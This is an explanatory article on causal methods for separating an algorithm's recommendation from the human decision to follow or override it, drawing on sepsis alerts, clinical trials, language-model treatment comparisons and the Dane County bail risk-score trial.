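# Separating an AI Recommendation's Contribution from Human Decisions to Follow or Override It

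## The recommendation, the decision and the outcome

Many algorithms advise people instead of replacing them. A court gives a judge a risk score before a bail hearing, a hospital's software suggests a treatment to a doctor, and an employer sends a hiring manager a rating of each applicant. The person can usually accept, modify or ignore the advice. This makes the algorithm hard to evaluate, because every result depends on both the advice and how the person uses it. An accurate algorithm also doesn't guarantee good assisted decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a count of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone and the two together; the combination performed best in only 16. To separate the algorithm's contribution from the person's, researchers have mainly used methods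 from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under different conditions.

Suppose a hospital's software recommends an antibiotic for a patient with an infection. The doctor sees the recommendation and prescribes the drug, and the patient recovers. Several explanations fit. The recommendation may have changed the doctor's mind, and the drug may have cured the patient. The doctor might have prescribed the drug anyway. The patient might have recovered without it, in which case the decision made no difference. Or the doctor may follow the software only with patients who are likely to do well, so the recommendations the doctor follows would tend to precede good outcomes regardless of their quality.

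An algorithm can have a good record even when it advised no one. Bologheanu and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, trained an algorithm on old intensive care records to suggest when patients with sepsis should get corticosteroids. They then compared its suggestions with what doctors had actually done, and found the lowest mortality among patients whose treatment matched. A later review, *Glucocorticoid therapy for sepsis in the AI era*, gives mortality as 22.38% where the two agreed and 28.33% where they did not, and credits the difference to "adherence to the algorithm's guidance". But the doctors could not have adhered to its guidance, because the algorithm did not exist when they treated these patients. A decision counts as adherence only if it matches a recommendation that the person saw, and even then the match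 may have another cause.

### Notation

Four variables describe each case. R is the recommendation, Z is whether the decision-maker sees it (1 for yes, 0 for no), D is the decision and Y is the outcome. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses the same letters. In the antibiotic example, R = 1 means that the software recommends the drug, D = 1 means that the doctor prescribes it, and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. Bail researchers usually set Y = 1 for the bad outcome, such as a new crime, so a negative effect in their studies is an improvement. R has a value even when nobody sees the recommendation, as long as the software computes and stores it in the background, which is called silent recording.

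The remaining symbols stand for what would happen under a stated condition. D(1) is the decision the doctor would make for this patient with the recommendation shown, and D(0) is the decision with it hidden. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the drug, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The digit in D( ) refers to the display, while the digit in Y( ) refers to the decision. Y(D(1)) is the outcome that would follow from the doctor's decision after seeing the recommendation.

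Nobody observes both members of a pair. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives an example in which a loan officer decides an application with AI help, and nobody can then see how the same officer would have decided it without that help. This is why the explanations for the patient's recovery are hard to tell apart. In every row below, R, Z, D and Y all equal 1, so the hospital's records are identical.

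| Explanation | D(0) | D(1) | Y(0) | Y(1) | Gain from showing | Gain from following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice changed the decision and the drug worked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The doctor would have prescribed anyway and the drug worked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The advice changed the decision but the drug made no difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table has no row for the explanation that the doctor follows advice only with patients who are likely to do well. That explanation is about which patients end up in the "followed" group, so it can't be detected from any single patient's case.

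D(0) is also distinct from the unassisted decision, which is what the doctor would do if the hospital had no such software. A doctor who has worked with the tool for months may decide cases where it is hidden differently than if they had never used it.

### Three effects

The effect of showing is the average change in outcomes when recommendations go on display and people stay free to ignore them:

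E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))]

where E means the average over cases. A court that is thinking of adopting a risk score needs this number. It cannot make judges obey the score, only put it in front of them, so the cases in which judges ignore the score belong in the calculation.

The effect of showing a recommendation includes every change it causes before the decision, such as a change in how much further information people seek. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much further information to pay for. They prove that the advice never makes the final decision worse on average if the unknown fact has only two possible values, such as ill or healthy, but that it can if there are three. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, severely ill, or in a condition that makes the treatment harmful, and advice can make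 the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would still have improved the choice. Their measure counts only the quality of the decision, not the cost of the tests. The effect of showing a recommendation can therefore be negative even when the recommendation is informative.

The effect of following compares the recommended action with the alternative. For one case it is Y(R) − Y(1 − R), and its average is

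E[Y(R) − Y(1 − R)]

This is closer to what a clinician needs, because the clinician has already seen the recommendation and must decide whether to follow it. Strictly, the clinician needs the effect for patients like this one, given everything visible at the bedside. An average over all patients is a starting point, but a poor one if the software does well on routine cases and badly on unusual ones.

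Then there is the effect of following among changed decisions, the cases in which the person takes the recommended action only because the recommendation was on display:

E[Y(R) − Y(1 − R) | D(1) = R, D(0) ≠ R]

The vertical bar means "among cases where". The idea goes back to Imbens and Angrist (1994), who defined a "local average treatment effect" as the average effect of a treatment on the people whom an outside influence moves into or out of it. Wang and Baiocchi adapt it to algorithmic advice and call it "yielding" when the advice changes a person's decision. They ask whether people yield selectively, in the cases where yielding leads to better outcomes.

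A developer who wants to improve the advice should care most about the cases where it changes the decision. A recommendation to prescribe has no effect on a doctor who would have prescribed anyway or who will refuse regardless. Yet according to McLaughlin and Spiess, designers often choose the recommendations that would be best if everyone followed them. If the effect among changed decisions is negative, doctors are deferring to the advice in the wrong cases, and raising its average accuracy may not fix that. A redesigned algorithm will also sway different people on different cases, so an estimate for one version may not hold for the next.

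The three effects can differ widely, as an invented example with 1,000 patients shows. Doctors take the recommended action with 700 patients whether or not they see the recommendation, choose another action with 200 either way, and switch to the recommended action with the remaining 100 when they see it. Following the recommendation raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points among the 700 and by 5 points among the 100, but lowers it by 10 points among the 200, whose doctors had good reasons to choose differently. The average effect of following is then 12.5 points, and the effect among changed decisions is 5 points. The effect of showing is only half a point (5 points × 10%), or five extra recoveries per 1,000 patients, because seeing the recommendation changes the treatment of only 100 patients. Adherence is 80%. A vendor could accurately quote the 12.5 points, but a hospital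 that bought the software expecting that improvement would gain only half a point.

### What stands in the way of measuring them

Confounding occurs when something influences both the decision and the outcome, so comparing outcomes between decisions captures its influence too. A close counterpart of the antibiotic case is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which alerts hospital clinicians to possible sepsis. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and those they acted on quickly may have come from patients whose illness was easier to recognise, or from better-staffed shifts. Confounding can also make a tool look less effective than it is. *Mixed-methods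 evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that some clinicians in Kenyan clinics skipped an AI tool when they felt confident about a case. If those were the easy cases, the visits that involved the tool would have worse outcomes partly because the cases were harder.

Randomization removes confounding by leaving treatment assignment to chance. In a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a risk report only if the case number was even, so the two groups of cases otherwise differed only by chance. The case number determined whether the judge saw the report (Z), but the judge still made the decision (D) and chose when to follow the report. The trial therefore directly measures the effect of showing the report, while estimating the effect of following it requires further assumptions.

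Private information is what the decision-maker knows about a case that the algorithm does not. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the Dane County judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the arrestee's job and family. Such information is the best reason to let people override an algorithm, but it is also a source of confounding because it shapes the decision and often predicts the outcome. It is also easy to infer private information where there is none. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, points out that students who are likely to stay enrolled may also be the ones who ask for help with their schedules. Schedule advice would then be correlated with staying enrolled even if the advisers had no special insight into whom to help.

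Exclusion is the assumption that showing a recommendation affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. It is plausible in bail, where an arrestee usually doesn't know whether the judge has seen a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, note that it would fail if the judge told the arrestee about the recommendation and this changed the arrestee's behaviour. In medicine, it can fail in more ways. A doctor might prescribe the same antibiotic with or without the software but prescribe it a day sooner with it, or a patient might take the pills more reliably after hearing that the software also recommended them. In both cases, the outcome Y may change even though the recorded decision D does not.

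Monotone response is the assumption that a recommendation never pushes a decision away from the recommended action. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate it with hiring: advice to hire can turn a rejection into an offer, but never an offer into a rejection. A manager who resents the software, and turns down a candidate because the software recommended her, breaks the assumption. With enough managers like that, the effect of showing would blend the results of going along with the advice and the results of reacting against it, and the multiplication in the example above would no longer work. (Imai and colleagues also assume something they call monotonicity, but theirs is about outcomes: detaining an arrestee never makes a new crime more likely.)

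The last obstacle is selective labels, which means that the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example, since a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour met the problem while advising a microlending company. When the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, the company could check the system's warnings against the repayment records. When the system would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment to check. Hospitals have less of this problem because they can still observe whether an untreated patient recovers, but it applies fully where a condition comes to light only if the doctor orders a test.

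### Advice that is more than yes or no

The notation gives R and D two values each, but much real advice does not fit that form. When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the advice instead of whether the two agree. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes one such measure, the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first answer toward the advice, divided by the distance between that first answer and the advice. If the first answer already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Two-valued decisions have a similar problem, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision matches the advice.

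A person's final decision can depend more on their initial choice than on the AI's advice. In a pension experiment with 400 participants, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that participants who started one unit further from the recommended portfolio ended, on average, 0.93 units further from it. Most of the participants who ended close to the recommendation had started close to it.

Free-text advice is even harder to classify as followed or overridden. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a language model that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, and may suggest several possible diagnoses along with tests, referrals and treatments. A clinician can order the test, skip the referral and change the dose. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues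 (2026) examined 1,000 cases in which this kind of advice came with a high-severity alert. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If each case must be classified as either followed or not, adherence is 76.8% when partly following the advice counts and 19.5% when it doesn't. The effect of showing the advice is still well defined, because it depends only on outcomes with and without the advice on display. But the effect of following it is not, at least until someone specifies which part of the advice a clinician would have to follow.

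## Why comparing followed and overridden recommendations misleads

A hospital that uses a recommendation system soon has records of which recommendations its doctors followed and how the patients fared. The success rates of followed and overridden recommendations can differ greatly solely because of how the doctors chose which to follow, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect of following.

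In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 600 are easy and 400 are hard. Treatment succeeds in 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, whether people follow the AI's recommendation or override it. They follow it in 90% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones.

| Cases | Followed | Successes | Overridden | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (600) | 540 | 486 | 60 | 54 |
| Hard (400) | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
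| All (1,000) | 640 | 536 (83.8%) | 360 | 204 (56.7%) |

The followed cases do 27.1 percentage points better than the overridden cases, although following the recommendation has no effect on any followed case. The difference arises because 84% of the followed cases are easy, compared with 17% of the overridden ones.

The gap always splits into two parts. Let A = 1 when the person follows the recommendation (D = R) and A = 0 when the person overrides it. Then

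E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(R) − Y(1 − R) | A = 1] + {E[Y(1 − R) | A = 1] − E[Y(1 − R) | A = 0]}

The first part is the effect of following the recommendation in the cases where people followed it. The part in braces is selection bias, which is how much the two groups' outcomes would differ if everyone had overridden the recommendation. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 27.1 points.

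Selection bias can also make good advice look harmful. Suppose following the advice now raises the chance of success by 10 points in every case, from 80% to 90% in easy cases and from 40% to 50% in hard ones. People trust themselves with the easy cases and follow the advice in only 10% of them, but they are unsure about the hard cases and follow it in 75%. The followed cases then succeed 56.7% of the time and the overridden ones 73.8%, so the advice appears to lower the success rate by about 17 points when it actually raises the chance of success in every case where it is followed.

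People who rely on advice when they are unsure may be using it well. In a hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, the best-performing algorithm was designed on the assumption that people comply selectively, so that it changes only the decisions they are uncertain about. A company that judged such an algorithm by comparing followed and overridden recommendations might stop using it.

### When adjustment helps

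If the records show which cases were easy, an analyst can avoid the problem in the first example by comparing followed and overridden recommendations within easy cases and within hard cases, then averaging the differences. Both succeed 90% of the time in easy cases and 50% of the time in hard cases, so the estimated effect of following is correctly zero. Regression, matching and weighting extend this approach to many characteristics at once. They work if, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the choice to follow is unrelated to how the case would turn out under either decision. Each group of similar cases must also contain both followed and overridden recommendations.

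The first condition fails when the person deciding has private information. A doctor may override the software because a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest, and the severity of the illness may then cause the patient's death. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews in which clinicians who used a sepsis alert stressed what they could learn at the bedside. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". An analyst working from the same records as the software can't adjust for what the doctor saw.

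Adjusting for something related to the private information can leave most of the false gap in place. Suppose the records in the first example show the patient's age but not the case's difficulty, and sorting patients by age puts 80% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones in the right group. Adjusting for age then shrinks the false gap only from 27.1 points to 20.7. Collecting a million cases instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't shrink the remaining gap.

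Adjustment therefore works least well where overrides could help most. If doctors or hiring managers have no information beyond the algorithm's inputs, adjusting for those inputs may be enough, but there is also less reason to let them override its recommendations. Instrumental-variable estimates, which use chance differences in the advice people receive, can still work when people have private information, but they require other assumptions.

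### The Coronary Drug Project

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago in a trial where they knew roughly what the right answer was. Between 1966 and 1969, the Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of five drug treatments. Neither the men nor their doctors knew which treatment each man was receiving. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) describes how the trial tracked adherence, meaning whether the men took their assigned pills. Before randomization, every man took a placebo for two months, and only those who took at least 80% of their pills could enter the trial. Clinicians then inspected the men's pill bottles at visits every four months.

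One of the drugs, clofibrate, made little difference to survival. Over five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to it died, compared with 20.9% of those on the placebo. But many men hadn't taken their pills as prescribed, so the researchers looked at those who had. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the figures that they published in 1980:

| Five-year mortality | Took at least 80% of pills | Took less |
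|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The clofibrate row alone is weak evidence that the drug works when people take it, because the placebo row shows an even larger gap for pills with no active ingredient. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial made little difference.

The same pattern appeared in a later trial of aspirin after heart attacks, where 5.1% of the men and women who took their placebo reliably died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* reports that one study linked good adherence to fewer car and workplace accidents. People who take their pills may look after themselves better in other ways, and people who become seriously ill may stop taking them. The James Lind Library advises comparing everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned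 to the placebo, whether or not they took it, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. The counterpart for algorithms is the effect of showing a recommendation.

Murray and Hernán dispute the claim, which researchers made for years, that the trial proved no adjustment could make adherers and non-adherers comparable. In a 2016 reanalysis of the placebo group, they improved the original adjustment and added what clinicians had recorded at follow-up visits, such as new symptoms, other medication and laboratory results, because a man's health could change after the trial began and affect whether he kept taking his pills. They gave extra weight to men whose adherence was unusual for their medical history, so that a man who kept taking his pills as his health declined also represented similar men who stopped. The mortality gap fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with a 95% confidence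 interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

Their 2018 analysis used a more natural definition of adherence and took account of when each man died. It estimated the gap at 0.01 points, but the interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2, too wide to rule out the original gap. The 2016 result is therefore the better evidence that adjustment worked. Even so, Murray and Hernán could tell that it had worked only because a placebo should have almost no effect on mortality, and a hospital that adjusts its comparison of followed and overridden recommendations has no known answer to check against.

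### The TREWS sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), the sepsis alert discussed earlier, is a prominent modern case. It ran in five Johns Hopkins hospitals. When an alert appears, a clinician can open it and confirm it by recording that they believe the patient has sepsis. The main study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. For the other 2,657, they dismissed it, left it unanswered or confirmed it later. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an adjusted mortality difference of 3.3 points between these two groups (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), which is the gap mentioned earlier.

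The alert plausibly caused some of this difference. Delays in treating sepsis are associated with more deaths, and a companion study, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), found that patients with promptly confirmed alerts had their first antibiotic ordered 1.85 hours sooner. The mortality study adjusted for vital signs, laboratory results, severity, other illnesses and demographics. It also excluded patients already on antibiotics when the alert appeared, and it counted time from the alert, when a clinician could act on it.

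But confirming an alert means recording an opinion that the patient has sepsis. A clinician who already suspected sepsis would quickly confirm the alert and prescribe antibiotics, and might have prescribed them just as quickly without it. The 1.85-hour figure could arise in the same way, because it also compares patients by how clinicians responded. Among sepsis patients who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed alerts more often when the patient lacked key symptoms or was more acutely ill in general, and during evening and night shifts. These cases resemble the hard cases in the first example.

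Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed that confirming an alert can appear to reduce deaths even when the alert has no effect. They took the records of sepsis patients from two health systems and added an imaginary alert at a random time after each patient arrived. By the time of the alert, some patients had a result above a low threshold for lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The researchers assigned 60% of these patients to a group that stood in for prompt confirmation, and everyone else to a comparison group. The imaginary alert could not have helped anyone, yet mortality was 3.3% in the "confirmed" group and 6.4% in the comparison group in one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the other. The difference disappeared when they adjusted for whether a lactate result was available.

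In their reply, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, objected that real clinicians would not respond to a random alert in this way. They also checked what had happened before the real alerts:

| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
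| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

These differences are much smaller than the ones Nemati and colleagues had built into their simulation. When Adams and colleagues adjusted for them, along with the time of day and how busy the unit was, the mortality gap fell from 3.3 points to 2.7 and remained statistically significant. (Both sides have commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a startup called Healcisio, and Saria is affiliated with a company called Bayesian Health.)

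The simulation shows that this kind of comparison can produce a mortality gap even when the alert has no effect, but neither the simulation nor the reply settles whether that happened at Johns Hopkins. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, and an alert can't cause an order that came before it. The 19-point difference in cultures is therefore good evidence that clinicians in the promptly confirmed group were more often suspicious already. Adjusting for those orders is only a partial correction, much as adjusting for age was in the example, because the orders don't reveal all of that suspicion. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician's level of suspicion "cannot be directly measured". Some of the remaining 2.7 points may be a benefit of the alert, but the data can't show how much.

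Even a perfect adjustment would not tell another hospital what it would gain by installing TREWS. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study addresses the effect of confirming alerts promptly, not of showing them. It also leaves out patients without sepsis. In the companion study, the system flagged 31,591 hospital visits over two years, and only about a quarter met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. The 3.3 points would not reflect any harm from unnecessary treatment or distraction in the rest. Later accounts of the research can easily omit these limits. For example, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, calls it a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

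### Agreement with language models

Similar comparisons now exist for language models. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, used the records of 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to choose a treatment for each patient, then compared each choice with the treatment the patient had received. ChatGPT's choice matched in 31.1% of cases. No doctor had seen any of the recommendations, so they had no effect on the patients' care.

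Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice nevertheless had a 26% lower death rate in early-stage cancer and a 65% higher one in advanced cancer, after adjustment for clinical characteristics. A second method, which weighted patients to balance their recorded characteristics, put the death rate 15% lower in early-stage cancer and 51% higher in advanced cancer. Matching the other two models' choices was also associated with a lower death rate in early-stage cancer and a higher one in advanced cancer.

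The doctors' choices may explain this. In early-stage cancer, the models often recommended surgery or destroying the tumour with heat, which doctors tended to avoid when a patient's liver was weak, so the patients whose treatment matched had healthier livers. In advanced cancer, the models tended to recommend drugs or palliative care, while doctors often treated the tumour directly in patients in better condition. Among patients with advanced cancer, the disease had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of those who received the treatment ChatGPT recommended and 23.7% of those who did not.

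Unlike in the placebo comparison, the true effect of following the recommendations is unknown here. Surgery may well have helped some early-stage patients, in which case a model that recommended it was right. But the registry lacked detailed scans and patients' preferences, both of which can influence treatment and survival, so the adjusted figures can't separate the quality of the recommendations from the doctors' reasons for departing from them. Yang and colleagues describe their results as associations, but they also refer to "LLM-guided treatment groups", even though no language model had guided anyone's treatment.

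The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly choosing which clinicians had access to a language model's advice, then comparing the two groups' patients regardless of whether the clinicians followed the advice. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had access and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

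## Randomizing whether the recommendation is shown

The Kenyan trial randomized which clinicians had access to advice. The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized individual cases, so the same officials decided some cases with a risk report and others without it. This design measures the effect of showing the report and also makes it possible to estimate whether the officials made fewer mistakes with it, even though one kind of mistake cannot be observed.

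### The Dane County trial

The report came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses an arrestee's age and criminal record to rate the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a high risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County the main choice was between a signature bond, which releases the arrestee on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. Neither decision determines whether the arrestee goes free, since some arrestees pay the bail and others stay in jail because another authority wants them held.

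The county adopted the PSA in 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities, and let Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab test it. As Imai and colleagues describe the procedure, a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and nobody else knew which numbers were pending, so a prosecutor could not steer a case into one group. Staff in the clerk's office then calculated the PSA for every case. In even-numbered cases they gave the judge (called a commissioner in the county) a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. In odd-numbered cases they withheld the printout, an example of silent recording.

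Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the lawyers on both sides also had access to the report in the even-numbered cases. The effect of showing the report therefore includes anything the lawyers did with it, such as a defence lawyer pointing to a low score.

Assigning cases by number also kept other changes in the county from biasing the comparison. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that, before and during the trial, Dane County shortened the wait between arrest and hearing, expanded text-message reminders of court dates and replaced some arrests with citations. Comparing the periods before and after the county introduced the PSA would have mixed its effect with the effects of these changes, but in the trial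 they affected odd- and even-numbered cases alike.

The trial has two sets of results, which are easy to confuse. The 2020 interim report covered 2,262 arrests from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, with one year of follow-up, and Greiner and colleagues warned that this was too little for firm conclusions. Imai and colleagues, and later Ben-Michael and colleagues, developed their statistical methods on 1,891 of these interim cases, keeping only each person's first arrest so that a decision in one case could not affect a later case involving the same person.

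In the interim data, the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases with the PSA hidden and 948 with it shown. But the judge agreed with the PSA 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, so it still changed some decisions. Moves toward cash bail in some cases offset moves toward signature bonds in others.

The final report, from January 2024, covers all 30 months with two years of follow-up. It found modest shifts toward the recommendations, including among arrestees with a new-crime score of 5, the second-highest:

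| New-crime score of 5 | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| PSA hidden | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Showing judges the PSA had no clear effect on outcomes. Across all cases, 28% of arrestees were arrested or cited for a new crime when the judge had the PSA and 27% when the judge did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

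### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues assess whether the PSA improved decisions by counting errors rather than by measuring the change in the crime rate. A court might reduce crime by imposing cash bail on everyone, but few people would call that better judgment. The researchers compare each decision with Y(0), which here is what the arrestee would do if released on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. A true negative is a signature bond for someone who commits no new crime.

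The court could observe the false negatives and true negatives because the judge gave those people signature bonds. Selective labels hide the false positives among the people who received cash bail, so nobody can calculate the judge's error rate with or without the PSA.

The *difference* between the two error rates can still be calculated. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either receives one, and is a true negative, or receives cash bail, and is a false positive. Because chance assigned the cases, the share of such people is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. Writing FP, TN and FN for the shares of cases of each kind, with 1 for the PSA shown and 0 for hidden,

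FP₁ + TN₁ = FP₀ + TN₀

and therefore

FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀)

If true negatives fall by one point, false positives must rise by one point. The change in the total error rate is therefore (FN₁ − FN₀) − (TN₁ − TN₀), and every term is observable.

Suppose each group has 100 arrestees, of whom an unknown number, N, would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown | Change |
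|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (true negative) | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 28 | +3 |
| Cash bail, no new crime if released (false positive) | N − 60 | N − 59 | +1 |
| All errors | N − 45 | N − 46 | −1 |

If N is 70, the judge makes 25 errors without the PSA and 24 with it. If N is 80, the figures are 35 and 34. We can't tell from the data which value of N is right, but the PSA prevents one error either way.

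Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how bad each type of error is. In this example, the PSA prevents two false negatives and adds one false positive. Someone who thinks an unnecessary demand for cash bail is three times as bad as a missed new crime would conclude that the PSA made decisions worse (−2 + 3 = +1).

This argument holds however much private information the judge uses, unlike the adjusted comparisons of followed and overridden advice. It requires exclusion, which is plausible in bail but could fail here. The judge could also order monitoring, drug testing or a ban on contacting someone, and the PSA's recommendation covered the level of supervision. If the printout changed those conditions, signature bonds in the two groups were not quite the same.

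Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA did not significantly change false negatives, false positives or the total error rate. In a slightly earlier version of the interim data, published by Imai and colleagues, false negatives for new crime were 22.4% of cases with the PSA hidden and 21.3% with it shown, and true negatives were 52.4% and 53.1%. The identity therefore implies that the error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the PSA. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher, so the interim trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

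### The algorithm on its own

A court might also want to know whether the PSA would do better without the judge. This is harder to answer because the algorithm didn't make the decisions in any group of cases in the trial. Silent recording helps by showing what the algorithm would have done in every case, but the outcomes are missing in some of the cases that matter.

Among the 100 arrestees in the example whose PSA was hidden, suppose the algorithm would have imposed cash bail on 20 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds, 5 of whom committed a new crime. Replacing the judge's decisions with the algorithm's would remove 5 false negatives and create 15 false positives, a net increase of 10 errors. Suppose the algorithm would also have given signature bonds to 8 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Nobody knows how those 8 would have behaved on signature bonds. The algorithm would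 correct 8 of the judge's errors if none of them would have committed a new crime, and make 8 new errors if all of them would have. Overall, the algorithm would make between 2 and 18 more errors than the judge.

The true difference could be anywhere in that range, but here the judge is better even on the assumption most favourable to the algorithm. The width of the range is twice the number of people whom the algorithm would release and the judge would not, so it shrinks as the two agree more. The other half of the trial can narrow it further if seeing the PSA leads the judge to give signature bonds to some people who would otherwise have received cash bail, because researchers can then observe how those people behave. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail against a recommended signature bond in 9.4% of cases with the PSA hidden and 7.4% with it shown, so the range for the error rate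 was at most about 15 points wide.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would produce substantially more false positives than the judge, whether or not the judge had the tool, because it recommended cash bail more readily. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. For new crime, the evidence favoured the judge over the PSA if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the evidence did not favour the PSA at any weighting between 0.01 and 100.

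The same method can test an algorithm that was not used in the trial, as long as someone can compute its recommendation for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open language model, on the information that goes into the PSA. It too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model and was not given the police officer's account of the arrest, so the result is a poor guide to what a newer model with the full file could do.

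*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, made the three-way comparison across 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Dane County fits this pattern only in part, because the judge appears to have been better than the PSA but had no detectable gain from seeing it. The experiments predate today's much stronger models, so the average may have shifted.

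### Preventable, risky and safe cases

Judging decisions by Y(0) alone has an odd consequence. If a man would commit a new crime whether or not the judge demands cash bail, then cash bail counts as the correct decision, although it achieves nothing. Imai and colleagues avoid this by sorting arrestees according to what they would do under both decisions:

| Group | New crime on signature bond, Y(0) | New crime on cash bail, Y(1) |
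|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Risky | Yes | Yes |

A helpful tool should lead the judge to impose cash bail on more people in the preventable group and fewer in the safe group. The right effect on the risky group depends on how a court weighs the drawbacks of detention. The table omits people who would commit a new crime only if they received cash bail, because Imai and colleagues assume there are none. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if raising the money strained arrestees financially.

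Under that assumption, the decision affects outcomes only in the preventable group, which gives a simple formula for the effect of showing:

E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))] = −(share of preventable cases) × (rise in the share of them who receive cash bail)

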